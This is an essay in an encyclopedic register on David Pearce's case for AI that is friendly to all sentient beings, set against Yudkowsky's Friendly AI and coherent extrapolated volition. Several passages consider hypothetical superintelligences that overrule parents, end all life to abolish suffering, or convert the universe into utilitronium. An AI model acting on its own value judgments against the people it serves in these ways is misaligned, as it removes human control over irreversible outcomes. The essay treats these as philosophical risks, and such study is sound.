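# "Friendly to whom?": David Pearce's case for AI friendly to all sentient beings

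## Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition, and where Pearce's objection comes from

Sentience-friendly AI is the British philosopher David Pearce's term for artificial intelligence whose goals include the well-being of all sentient beings. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Pearce uses the term to argue against "Friendly AI", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2001, and above all against coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent machine should do. Both proposals direct the machine's friendliness at human beings, and Pearce thinks this wrongly privileges one species.

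The dispute is part of the problem of value specification, which is deciding which values, and whose, an AI should serve. Suppose a government puts a very capable AI in charge of farming and tells it to feed us as well and as cheaply as it can. The AI first needs some account of who "us" includes. If the word covers only the country's citizens, buying up grain that people abroad need may count as a success. If it covers all of humanity, keeping pigs in crowded sheds may still count as an excellent plan, because the pigs' distress matters only where it bothers a human. Knowing more about farming does not settle who counts, so somebody has to decide, and a designer who leaves the word vague is still making a choice.

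### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming" actions by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He expected such systems to improve quickly and perhaps far beyond human ability, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying limited or believing something false. "Friendly" describes outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, and he did not propose copying the human instinct for friendship.

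His glossary is a little broader than his definition of the field. The entry for "Friendliness" describes an AI that does what you ask as long as this hurts nobody else, and that causes no involuntary pain or death. In principle, "nobody else" could include animals such as pigs. But the definition mentions only humans and makes a human the judge.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write out a final list of good deeds. He imagined a country where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers had been wrong about what acting well involves. Yudkowsky still had to decide what the AI should consult instead of simply trusting its programmers' list.

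He could not answer that an intelligent AI would work out good values, because the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, gives the standard example of a superintelligence that might value paperclips as supremely as the interests of sentient beings, and turn the reachable universe into paperclips.

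### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A while his "volition" is for box B, so someone who hands him box A obeys him without helping him.

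Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation on a reference site, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator, and there is none, but there is lemonade. You imagine what your friend would want if they knew this, conclude that they would want the lemonade, and bring it. To do this, you model your friend's mind, change one thing about the model, and act on the choice that the changed model predicts.

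CEV applies the same procedure to everybody. The AI first models each person now alive, from a complete readout of the brain if it can get one and from an approximation if it cannot. It then idealises each model in three directions:

- More knowledge, as with the refrigerator.
- More arguments considered. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.
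- Better self-knowledge, and to some degree better self-control. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes believes that pure goodness of heart moves him. Shown a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and would change his mind.

In Yudkowsky's original wording, the idealised people should also have "grown up farther together". People's views develop partly through other people, so the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell.

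Finally, the AI compares the results and acts where they agree. Nearly all the idealised humans would presumably want not to become paperclips, so the AI prevents that. They would probably not agree about pizza toppings, so it does not act on those. Yudkowsky allows a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity to cancel a weak, confused one among 60%. He also names three things that should make the AI hesitate. "Spread" is unpredictability in what the idealised person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. All three weaken the case for a veto much more slowly than the case for steering humanity towards a particular outcome. If the overall result is too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather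 than guess.

Weighing the voices against each other is still a weak point. Arbital uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament, whose members bargain and can concentrate their influence on what they care about most. In Bostrom's original version, if the bargaining fails, each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this would let a few malicious members extort the others. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The expected value of the lottery for the others is about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to build hell. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery.

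Pearce also doubts the procedure itself, apart from the question of species. He asks whether anyone could formalise CEV more uniquely than Rousseau's "General Will". People who all endorsed it might disagree about what it requires, and reconciling them would take a "meta-CEV", which somebody would have to run. Yudkowsky's design partly answers this, because the AI ignores matters on which people's idealised wishes fail to cohere, and those wishes determine how the extrapolation proceeds, even if that means rewriting the whole process. But the programmers still have to write the first version before there are any idealised wishes that could correct it.

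The first version also specifies whose wishes to compute. CEV's extrapolation base is the set of beings whose idealised wishes it uses, and Yudkowsky limits it to humankind. His formula begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Pearce inserts "human" when he quotes it, making it "our (human) wish", and a few lines later asks, "And who are 'we'?" The insertion is fair, since Yudkowsky refers in the preceding sentence to the volition "of humankind". Other animals would be included only if idealised humans later chose to widen the base, a possibility with its own literature.

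Arbital considers CEV far too hard for the first powerful AI, because it would give the machine an open-ended goal with nobody supervising, and even phrases like "know more" are difficult to define without building in values. Arbital says the first system should instead be a "Task AGI", a general AI that does some limited job for its operators. The people involved could agree in advance to use CEV for a later one. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure written into it, but both might accept one that works out the answer from evidence. In 2004 Yudkowsky was already warning readers that arguing over the goal was easy, fun and distracting while the technical problem of making an AI keep any goal remained unsolved.

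So Pearce is objecting to an ideal rather than to a system that somebody is about to switch on, but I think his objection still matters.

 

If the first machine were limited, people could still argue later about how to treat animals, but an autonomous superintelligence acting on CEV might settle the question permanently.

### The abolitionist project

Pearce came to AI through what he calls the abolitionist project, the use of biotechnology to end suffering in every species, which he has advocated since his book *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). EA Forum's *David Pearce* describes his aim as minds that run on "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". This hedonic recalibration would raise the baseline of mood so that life varies between degrees of well-being, while people keep most of their preferences. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection from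 his own website, Pearce gives a rough illustration: if experience now runs from −10 through 0 to +10, he imagines a future range of +70 to +100. A drop from +100 to +70 could still warn of danger, as pain does now, but would never feel bad.

Pearce's main tool for humans is gene editing by prospective parents. For wild animals, he proposes gene drives, which can spread a chosen gene through a population even if it would ordinarily lower fitness. He would turn predators into plant-eaters and control fertility across species at the same time, because otherwise the herbivores would multiply and starve. AI would do much of the monitoring. He has long expected this to take centuries. In HedWeb (2026), he asks whether "abolitionist AI" could do it this century, though he fears that politics makes this hope utopian.

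Pearce states his ethics most clearly in an interview, Pearce and Joy (2025), *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which looks back on the book after thirty years. "I'm a negative utilitarian," he tells William Joy. His version is strict. He holds that preventing and finally abolishing experience below hedonic zero is "all that ethically matters", and that happiness is at most a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. He would refuse a city full of happy people if their happiness depended on the torment of one child.

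Pearce is also wary of discussing his negative utilitarianism, because talk of it soon turns to the objection that it recommends painlessly destroying the world. He insists that people of many religious and secular views can support the abolitionist project without sharing his ethics. That seems right, since people can think a pig's pain counts without being negative utilitarians. But his ethics do affect what he means by being friendly to a creature, and few people would use the word his way. In the same interview, he calls Darwinian life "virulent malware" and says that present-day humans, like other animals, should be "reprogrammed or retired".

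### The two essays and the later texts

Pearce makes his case mainly in two essays that are easy to confuse. Both are dated 2012 on the same website, and both compare "human-friendly" superintelligence with an "Aryan-friendly" one.

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce 2012) reached print first, as chapter 11 of the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. It is mainly about how humans might become superintelligent by rewriting their own genomes. Friendliness comes up in a section on whether "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have to be benevolent. Pearce uses this term for a mind that masters both the formal properties of minds and what experiences feel like from within. The section includes the Aryan comparison, on page 209, but does not discuss CEV. Pearce's online version dates the volume 2013 and differs from the printed chapter in places, for instance by adding the gene-editing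 method CRISPR.

Pearce defines sentience-friendly AI and criticises CEV in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*. It appeared as chapter 4 of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gouveia, 2020), with "Human" in place of "Humans" in the title. The book came out on 7 July 2020 (Vernon Press, 2020). Pearce dates the web text "2012, last updated 2026", so parts of it may be much later than 2012. For example, it uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute throughout, while the 2012 Springer chapter uses the organisation's old name, the Singularity Institute. The criticism of CEV was probably in the 2020 printing, since the book's list of acronyms includes CEV, although another chapter could account for the entry.

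Pearce has kept returning to the subject in less formal settings. An interviewer for Sentience Research credited him with more than 400 answers on the question site Quora. He told What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher? that sentience-friendly biological intelligence will be harder to create than sentience-friendly AI. In 2025 he spoke at two AI for Animals events, in Berkeley about ending suffering among animals on Earth and in London about AI-run rescue missions to any other planets where animals suffer.

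Pearce addresses Friendly AI most directly in a posting from the same year, headed "on building sentience-friendly AI". He believes that digital computers cannot be sentient, so he does not count today's AI systems among the beings to whom AI should be friendly. But he writes in HedWeb that, given a sound theory of consciousness, engineers could build insentient machines that reliably detect sentience and treat sentient beings well. In their interview, Joy asks him which human values an AI should follow, and why human values should be the best ones. Pearce replies that agony is bad for anyone, anywhere, regardless of species, and adds that this claim of objective disvalue runs counter to the orthogonality thesis.

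## What sentience-friendly AI means, and the argument for it

Pearce makes his case in essays, slides and replies to critics, and never lays it out step by step. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suffering and well-being matter in themselves, because of how they feel to the one who has them.
2. The species of the one who has them makes no difference to how much they matter.
3. A human-friendly AI gives full weight to human experiences, and gives weight to those of other animals only as far as humans care about them.
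4. So a human-friendly AI has a biased target, and a superintelligence should be friendly to all sentient beings instead.

Pearce bases the first premise on what agony is like. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, he can make no sense of the idea that his own unbearable agony might not matter: "Agony that doesn't inherently matter isn't agony." He supports the second premise in HedWeb's *Overcoming Anthropocentric Bias* (2013), a set of his comments on a blog post about eating meat. You know that your own agony is bad for you, and science finds nothing special about the place and time you occupy. So if somebody else's equal agony seems less important than yours, Pearce thinks you are making a mistake of perspective, like thinking a street lamp is brighter than a star. A critic could accept all the science and still ask why an agony that is bad for a pig gives a human any reason to act. Pearce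 admits that "a lot more needs to be said" to make this kind of realism about value work.

Under the second premise, beings deserve equal consideration only if they are comparably sentient, so Pearce gives a mosquito less weight than a pig. This could also count against humans. He wonders whether a sperm whale might feel things at least as intensely as we do, since it has a larger limbic system, the ancient part of the brain behind our core emotions.

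The third premise fits coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is based only on human wishes. But defenders of CEV can reply that idealised humans might care a great deal about pigs.

### The pig, the toddler and the "Aryan-friendly" machine

Pearce supports the second premise mainly by comparing a factory-farmed pig to a toddler who cannot yet talk. He thinks the pig is at least as sentient. We would call it wrong for an AI running a nursery to keep toddlers in crates to save money, even if no adult ever found out or minded. If a pig in a crate feels as much as a toddler would, we need a reason to judge an AI differently for doing the same to pigs.

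Pearce argues in HedWeb that a toddler's potential to grow up cannot be the reason we protect her. He gives the example of a toddler whose progressive disorder will kill her before her third birthday. Nobody thinks she deserves less love and care.

Pearce's claim that a pig and a child are equally sentient is less secure. He argues that our most intense feelings come from the limbic system rather than from the brain structures behind grammar. Pigs have a limbic system too, so they can probably suffer badly, but nobody has a scale for comparing a pig's distress with a child's. Pearce does not need the two to be equal. Even if the pig felt a tenth as much, an AI that gave its pain no weight of its own would still be ignoring suffering that matters.

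In his "Aryan-friendly" comparison, Pearce imagines a world where the Nazis won the Second World War and Aryan researchers warn their colleagues about the danger of a superintelligence that is not Aryan-friendly. These researchers might be careful and sincere, and everyone they consulted might approve of their goal. The example shows that a machine can be safe for its designers and terrible for everyone else, but it doesn't show that species is like race, which the second premise requires. Nazi beliefs about the people they murdered were false, whereas humans and pigs do differ in many ways. Pearce needs the toddler comparison to show that those differences have little to do with how much pain matters.

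Pearce also suggests that "human-friendly superintelligence" may turn out to be incoherent, like "cannibal-friendly superintelligence". The comparison does not show this either, because a goal can be vile and still make sense. Engineers could presumably give a machine an Aryan-friendly goal. Human-friendly superintelligence would be incoherent only if every true superintelligence had to care about all points of view, which is a separate claim.

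Finally, Pearce asks whether an empathetic posthuman would view "killer apes" like us any more kindly than we view people who murder children. This argument works best against anyone who thinks humans may use pigs because humans are cleverer, since by that rule a cleverer being may use humans.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2015) has nearly the same goal for AI. He thinks it matters less whether AI is friendly to us than whether it favors promoting well-being for all the sentient beings it encounters, "itself included". Pearce would not include the AI itself if it were a digital machine, since he denies that digital computers can be conscious. Singer also accepts that, from an impartial point of view, it would not in itself be a catastrophe if other conscious, intelligent beings replaced our species, an implication that the word "friendly" tends to obscure.

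### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams rejected the second premise in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He denied that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. Racists seldom treat "he's white" as a complete reason, and instead make up supporting claims about intelligence or character. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for rescuing or sparing someone, and much of ordinary morality depends on it. Williams also thought there was no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, so we could care specially about each other without a cosmic justification.

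Williams also imagined superior beings judging us, in his case benevolent, fair-minded aliens who had concluded that things would go better without humans. He thought that a human who listened to their reasons and joined them would have gone badly wrong, and that the only question left would be which side you are on.

But any group can ask that question, and Pearce's Aryan researchers certainly would. Williams can repeat that race and species are different kinds of reason, but even a good kind of loyalty has limits. A mother may feed her own child before the neighbour's, but she may not take the neighbour's child's dinner to give hers seconds, and nobody would let her write a child welfare law that protected only her own child. An AI that runs the world's farms is more like the law than like the mother.

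Other reasons for putting humans first are more modest. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, discuss several from Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*. You may have special duties to a person because of your relationship, and you may know better how to help a nearby human than a distant insect. A preprint of the same review (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) also includes Sebo's argument that our species has to look after and educate itself if it is to keep looking after anyone else.

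These reasons affect whom to help first, but they do not make the pig's pain any less bad, so they do not undermine the second premise. They do weaken the step to Pearce's conclusion, because they allow for an AI that counts every creature's suffering and still gives humans some priority.

### Ten million ants

The number of insects poses a problem for the first premise. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong start from the idea, common among utilitarians, that we owe a creature concern in proportion to its capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. They suppose that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity, which they consider a reasonable scientific view. The roughly 10¹⁹ living insects would then count for as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the human population. Even if insects had only a 10% chance of being sentient in this way, a council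 with seats in proportion to probable sentience would have about a hundred insect representatives for every human one.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. They leave the answer open, but if each ant counts for a millionth of a human, the colony counts for ten people and the neighbour should die. They raise a similar problem about AI. If future systems can deliberate consciously as well as humans can, many ethical theories would give them at least equal rights, and there might be a great many of them with interests opposed to ours. One of the two philosophers is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that leads to that conclusion.

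These sums require more than Pearce's first premise. You can believe that an ant's pain matters in itself and still deny that the pain of enough ants would be as bad as a human death, just as many people deny that enough headaches would be. But an AI with power over the whole planet would need some rule for such trade-offs, and "be friendly to all sentient beings" does not provide one.

If Pearce's view of digital computers is right, it solves the AI half of the problem. His view of insects has been less consistent. In the 2013 comments he suggests that an insect's separate nerve clusters may feel pain, but that there is probably no single subject who feels it. He points out that some locusts keep eating while a predator devours their tail end. But he also favours erring on the side of caution about ants, and in the 2025 postings on HedWeb he says invertebrates have a pleasure-pain axis and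 ants enjoy morphine as humans do. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose book Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also review, treats all adult insects as candidates for sentience because their brains contain a structure called the central complex.

Pearce has a better answer in the abolitionist project itself, since editing an insect's genes so that it cannot suffer does not require harming a human. He would begin with the higher vertebrates, which he thinks existing technology could help, and leave insects to the next century or later. But this order depends on what humans can manage. A superintelligence might be able to start on the insects at once, and then it would have to decide how much human welfare to give up for them.

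### Four kinds of friendliness

What would the machine actually do? Pearce offers four possibilities, each with a question mark after it.

High-tech Jainism takes its name from an Indian religion whose monks and nuns sweep the ground in front of them to avoid crushing insects. In the slides *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce compares humans among insects with posthumans among humans, and hopes that in both cases the stronger party will take care not to harm the weaker. His high-tech version would go well beyond avoiding harm, using drones, satellites and tiny robots to watch over wild animals and intervene when one was about to suffer.

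"Uplift" would turn existing creatures into what Pearce calls "posthuman smart angels". In the slides, Pearce defends this by analogy with educating babies, which aims to replace them with adults but which nobody calls killing them. The analogy is weak for most animals, because a baby is already developing into an adult, while a mouse is not developing into an angel and it is hard to say how much of it would be left after the change.

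Gradients of bliss are the result of the hedonic recalibration that Pearce has long advocated.

The last possibility is a "utilitronium shockwave". Utilitronium, or hedonium, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and the shockwave would consist of self-copying probes that spread it through the universe at close to the speed of light. Pearce grants that this would end all existing life. A machine designed to get the most pleasure from every atom would convert humans, pigs and even happy posthumans into utilitronium, because their atoms would produce more pleasure in that form. Intelligence would also disappear, except for whatever the probes needed to keep spreading.

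Pearce says this looks like a textbook unfriendly outcome, but he does not quite rule it out. He notes that we call it unfriendly because we think of each creature as a self that lasts through time and can lose its future. A superintelligence might not believe in such selves. It might see one stretch of experience giving way to a much better one, as when you wake from a nightmare.

This shows that "sentience-friendly" is ambiguous. An AI could be friendly to sentient beings, the particular creatures that exist, or to sentience, in which case it would aim to make experience as good as possible, whoever has it. The example of the pig and the toddler supports friendliness to beings. But if the AI reasons only from Pearce's first premise, it may well choose the utilitronium.

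In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) considers why almost everybody dislikes the idea. People expect that the bliss would not be theirs, whereas someone with a higher baseline of mood would keep most of their memories and values. He is not sure this reaction makes sense, since few people complain that an orgasm lasts too long because they lose their sense of self. As a compromise, he suggests converting the rest of the reachable universe into utilitronium and leaving an island, or an archipelago, to beings who prefer gradients of bliss. He thinks most of them would hardly mind, just as people today would shrug if told that a rock on the far side of the Moon had become utilitronium.

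### Is recalibration neutral?

Pearce proposes hedonic recalibration as an alternative or complement to CEV. He calls it neutral between utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and pluralism, and between religions. For example, a devout Catholic and a committed atheist could both wake up happier every morning and still disagree about God.

For adults who choose it, this is fairly convincing. Some people would object that grief or remorse ought to hurt, but they could decline.

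Predators are a harder case. Pearce wants to turn them into plant-eaters, and until that is possible he would feed them cultured meat and keep them away from their prey. But a lion that no longer wants to hunt has not kept most of its preferences. Anyone who values wild nature for its own sake, or thinks that humans have no right to redesign other species, will also see this as taking sides. In an online discussion, *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, one participant told him to "leave cats alone" because they can make their own life choices. Pearce replied that we would rescue a small child from a lion's jaws, so it would be perverse not to rescue a being of comparable sentience. In the 2025 postings he adds that prey animals never consented to being eaten, and that we should act in their best interests as we do for infants.

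These arguments are serious and may be right, but they take one side of a moral dispute, and a neutral proposal would not need them. Pearce expects the dispute to be fierce. After he discussed his ideas on German television in 2025, one viewer compared transhumanists to the racial theorists of the Third Reich. Pearce makes roughly the same charge against human-friendly AI.

People who refuse recalibration raise a different problem. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce predicts that most religious believers and other traditionalists will not seek biological enhancement for themselves or their children, and that messy democratic compromise will probably last for centuries. He has since stressed that people who accept a happier baseline could keep their values. That may persuade some traditionalists, but it does not settle what should happen to the children of those who still refuse. Suppose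 two parents reject gene editing and have a daughter who inherits severe depression. By Pearce's first two premises, her misery matters as much as anyone's, and her parents' beliefs do not reduce it. A sentience-friendly AI would have a strong reason to overrule them. If it held back, it would be because its makers had also told it to respect parents' choices, and that instruction would need a justification other than the argument for sentience-friendliness.

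Traditionalists may also worry that recalibration could lead beyond the better mood people had agreed to. In the 2025 postings on HedWeb, Pearce suggests that gradients of bliss may be only a transitional era, and that later generations could engineer them "arbitrarily close to pure hedonium".

### The February 2026 talk

Pearce discussed the dangers of his own programme at the Sentient Futures Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Pearce (2026), in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, lists "abolitionist" superintelligence as a potential existential risk. A machine whose goal is to end suffering could reach it by killing everything that can suffer. He also lists classical utilitarian superintelligence, because it might launch the utilitronium shockwave.

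The 2026 slides put the abolitionist machine first, which is more a change of emphasis than of view. In 2012 Pearce had already warned that compassionate negative utilitarians with the right technical skills might try to wipe out humanity. He also noted in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* that a universe of nothing but paperclips would count as sentience-friendly for someone who believes, with the philosopher David Benatar, that coming into existence is always a harm. But in the 2019 text he focused more on arguing that classical utilitarianism might be the greater threat, because a negative utilitarian's duties end once suffering does.

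Pearce proposes two safeguards. One is to fix suffering genetically, so that everybody loves life and nobody wants to end it. The other is to write "the sanctity of all sentient life" into law and computer code, which he again calls high-tech Jainism.

The second safeguard is a large addition to the argument, because the four steps don't rule out painless killing, and under Pearce's own negative utilitarianism such killing isn't wrong in itself. To make the machine safe, he has to borrow a rule from an ethical tradition that values life as well as the absence of suffering. Even that rule may not be enough. A machine could keep every living animal safe and happy but let none of them breed, which would empty the planet without killing anyone. Pearce's plan for wild animals already includes AI control of their fertility, and on the same slides he returns to his phrase "reprogrammed or retired"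 and asks, "What's the difference?"

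## Whether animals should have a say in an AI's values, or only human concern for them

A superintelligent AI could take a hen into account in two ways. It could act only on people's wishes, which might protect her if people care about her but wouldn't give her a say. Or it could give her a say by working out what she would want if she knew more and could think it over, and weighing her wishes along with everybody else's.

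An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does what idealised humans would agree on wanting. This leaves room for human concern for animals but gives animals no say, because the extrapolation base contains only living humans. Hens would do well if people on reflection turned out to care a great deal about them, but nothing else in the design would help them.

As a middle position, an AI's makers could write animals' welfare directly into its goals without giving animals a say in them. A constitution can similarly protect toddlers without giving them a vote, and the protection doesn't lapse when most voters lose interest. Pearce seems to want this, since he defines sentience-friendly AI by the well-being of all sentient beings rather than by what animals would want after long reflection.

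### Do human wishes add up?

Pearce's first doubts about CEV concern humans. He compares it to Rousseau's "General Will" and objects that most people's core beliefs are largely false, muddled or contradictory. He suspects that nobody could combine logically irreconcilable values in one coherent utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome.

Yudkowsky answers on Arbital with the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but you can still help. You could offer all three toppings, explain the circle and ask again, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. If people's idealised wishes conflict on everything, not just on a few matters the AI can leave alone, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. Yudkowsky also warns against trying a dozen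 versions until one passes, because that version would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

This answer handles poison well and disagreement between humans fairly well, but it works less well for animals. The AI is supposed to stay out of the choice of pizza toppings because people will never agree about them, but choosing ham also affects pigs. If idealised humans disagreed about pig farming and the AI stayed out of it, farmers would continue to keep pigs in crates.

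Pearce also worries that if everyone wants pleasure above all, CEV might turn them all into utilitronium, which would defeat its purpose.

### "Why not include mammals?"

One of Arbital's three replies to this question is that we could be wrong to think that mammals matter. Putting them in the extrapolation base might make the mistake permanent, whereas extrapolating from humans alone could correct it. If nearly everyone would decide on reflection that mammals should have a say, their idealised wishes will give mammals one. If they wouldn't, Yudkowsky says, giving mammals a say wasn't right.

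That last step depends on his view that what is right is what we would want after ideal reflection. Pearce thinks a pig's agony is bad whatever humans conclude about it, so he thinks idealised humans could all agree and still be wrong. Leaving animals out could also become a permanent mistake that harms them.

Another reply is that animals' idealised wishes might be horrible. Arbital describes a scenario in which the other animals outvote humanity and choose a world where they become "God-Emperors" and rule over suffering animals of other kinds. This is a reason to deny animals votes but not to ignore their pain.

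The remaining reply is political. Not everyone cares about animals, and Yudkowsky wants to avoid a "slap-fight" over who gets to rule the world, so every living human gets a share of influence. Anyone who cares about animals can use part of their share to protect them. Nobody needs the agreement of other mammals, because they do not fund the project, cannot block it, and will not get angry if it leaves them out.

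Yudkowsky relies on this political reply because he admits that the other two would also let the people building the AI extrapolate only their own wishes. The builders could say that including the rest of humanity might be wrong, and that their own idealised wishes would correct the exclusion if it was a mistake. They could also say that strangers' idealised wishes might contain something horrific.

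But infants and uncontacted tribes can't object either, and CEV includes them. Arbital's reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems like being a jerk, that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons also apply to pigs, which are alive and powerless, and some of which will be present in that future. The third applies better to pigs than to uncontacted tribes, because many people take offence on behalf of pigs, while a tribe member's relatives mostly live in the same tribe and don't know that AI exists.

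Simplicity is the best of these reasons. Rival governments might agree on "everyone alive" without much negotiation, but they would argue about whether "every sentient being" includes shrimp and software. This makes a human base easier to agree on, but not fairer. A commenter on Arbital points out that if the aim is to prevent conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight. Researchers, investors and regulators would then get far more than babies. Yudkowsky gives babies an equal share because it seems fair, so he needs to explain why fairness should stop at humans.

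### Five people against ninety-five

Yudkowsky thinks animals would probably be safe even if most people didn't care about them, since CEV lets a few strong wishes outweigh many weak ones. He doubts that most of humanity would benefit much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

Some invented figures show when this works. Suppose that if animals suffered, 5 people in every 100 would each lose 100 units of whatever the AI adds up, and the other 95 would each gain 1. The animals' defenders would lose 500 units in total, which outweighs the others' gain of 95. If the 95 would each gain 10 instead, their total gain of 950 would outweigh the defenders' loss. The totals are equal when each of the 95 gains a little over 5.

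Yudkowsky's guess seems reasonable for factory farming, since someone who likes bacon would lose little if the AI could make identical bacon without a pig. Wild animals are less safe, because many people love wilderness and want it left as it is, with real hawks catching real mice, and a perfect imitation may not satisfy them. They want a wilderness that includes the mice's suffering, and may want it strongly, even though they don't want the suffering itself.

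The sum also leaves out the mice. If 200 mice each lost 10 units, their losses would add 2,000 units to the defenders' side, and protection would win by 2,500 to 950. An AI that counted their welfare directly could reach that total without asking what an idealised mouse would want.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky recognises that a caring minority could lose. He considers a world where 90% of people, even after idealisation, would happily create artificial people and hurt them. His remedy is a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the idealised wishes of those who contributed to the project. If the vote is no, the AI runs the extrapolation again without the parts that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the second vote is also no, the AI shuts down. He then asks why animals' wishes couldn't have a trial run with the same safeguard, and falls back on the political reply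 that mammals aren't part of the bargain.

The dictator lottery that Thomas Cederborg criticised would give animals' defenders some power, because everyone else would have to bargain with people who might win. But it would give sadists power in the same way. Without the lottery, somebody has to design a rule that gives the 5 defenders enough power to protect the mice and gives 5 sadists much less.

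### Sentientist CEV

Adrià Moret's 2023 paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes giving animals the say that Yudkowsky denies them. Moret's Sentientist CEV would extrapolate the wishes of all present and future sentient beings, including digital minds if any can feel. He argues that designers can't leave the AI to work out whose wishes to consult, because the AI needs an answer before it can consult anyone.

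Moret compares ordinary CEV to two versions that nobody would accept. One extrapolates only the values of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, and the other extrapolates only the values of men. Men might decide, after ideal reflection, to care about women's interests as much as their own, but we would still reject the men-only version because they might not. Moret thinks humans are even less likely to care this much about animals' interests, since people tend to care most about those who resemble them and have already built factory farms for the sake of taste.

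Moret thinks the stakes are also higher because of suffering risks, events that would cause vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they find nature beautiful. An AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations, or create small sentient programs inside itself. Moret argues that animals and digital minds would be easier victims than humans, because copying a digital mind could take few resources, wild animals breed without supervision, and it is harder to tell whether such beings are in pain. Even a small chance of suffering on this scale would be a strong reason to give the possible victims a say.

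Moret proposes a special rule for future beings. At each moment, the AI acts on the idealised wishes of whoever exists then. After acting, it includes any new beings and decides again. He rejects the more obvious rule of satisfying whoever will exist after the action, because the AI could exploit it. It might create a trillion digital minds whose only wish is that two and two make four, and their satisfied wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Under Moret's rule, the beings who already exist would have to want the new ones, knowing that the new ones would then get a say.

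The drawback is that the animals that would suffer get no say until they exist. If humans wanted to fill a planet with wildlife, the AI might start doing it. Moret accepts this but expects the AI to intervene almost at once, because the new animals' wishes would count overwhelmingly against their suffering.

Similarly, he answers the worry that predators' wishes would make the AI violent by saying that the prey's wish not to be hunted would be stronger than any wish to hunt. He rejects the charge that his plan is undemocratic, arguing that democracy should include everyone a decision affects, and that leaving out powerless animals is no less jerkish than leaving out powerless humans. He finds the appeal to simplicity unconvincing, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still. He doesn't think extrapolation would destroy the creatures it is meant to serve, because the AI would idealise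 models of their minds without changing their brains.

It is still unclear what idealising a hen would mean. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like, but points out that humans can't work out their own either. The two cases differ, though, because the friend who accepts lemonade is recognisably the same person who wanted orange juice. A hen who could weigh moral arguments would get nearly all her opinions from whatever the designers added, and another team might have produced a hen who disagreed with her. Giving all 10¹⁹ insects an equal say would also leave humans outnumbered by more than a billion to one.

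Moret's main argument requires much less than this. To prevent suffering on a vast scale, the AI only has to know that the victims want it to stop, which they already do. Including animals' welfare in the AI's goals would achieve most of what Moret wants, without anyone having to guess how animals would want society to be run.

Moret says that practical drawbacks might outweigh his case for trying to build Sentientist CEV. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A mistake might reverse the AI's goal, which would be worse the more beings the goal covered. People who preferred ordinary CEV might also fight back, and animals could end up worse off than if nobody had tried to build it.

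The AI researcher Stuart Russell was less worried about this in 2019. Moret reports his view that people's preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that a machine that looked further ahead than we do might protect animals well enough by serving those preferences. Russell also thought it hard to justify building a machine that gave animals more weight than people do. But a preference for animals' well-being can still be outweighed by a stronger preference, as it is by 500 to 950. And if people give animals too little weight, a machine that gives them exactly the same weight will not help.

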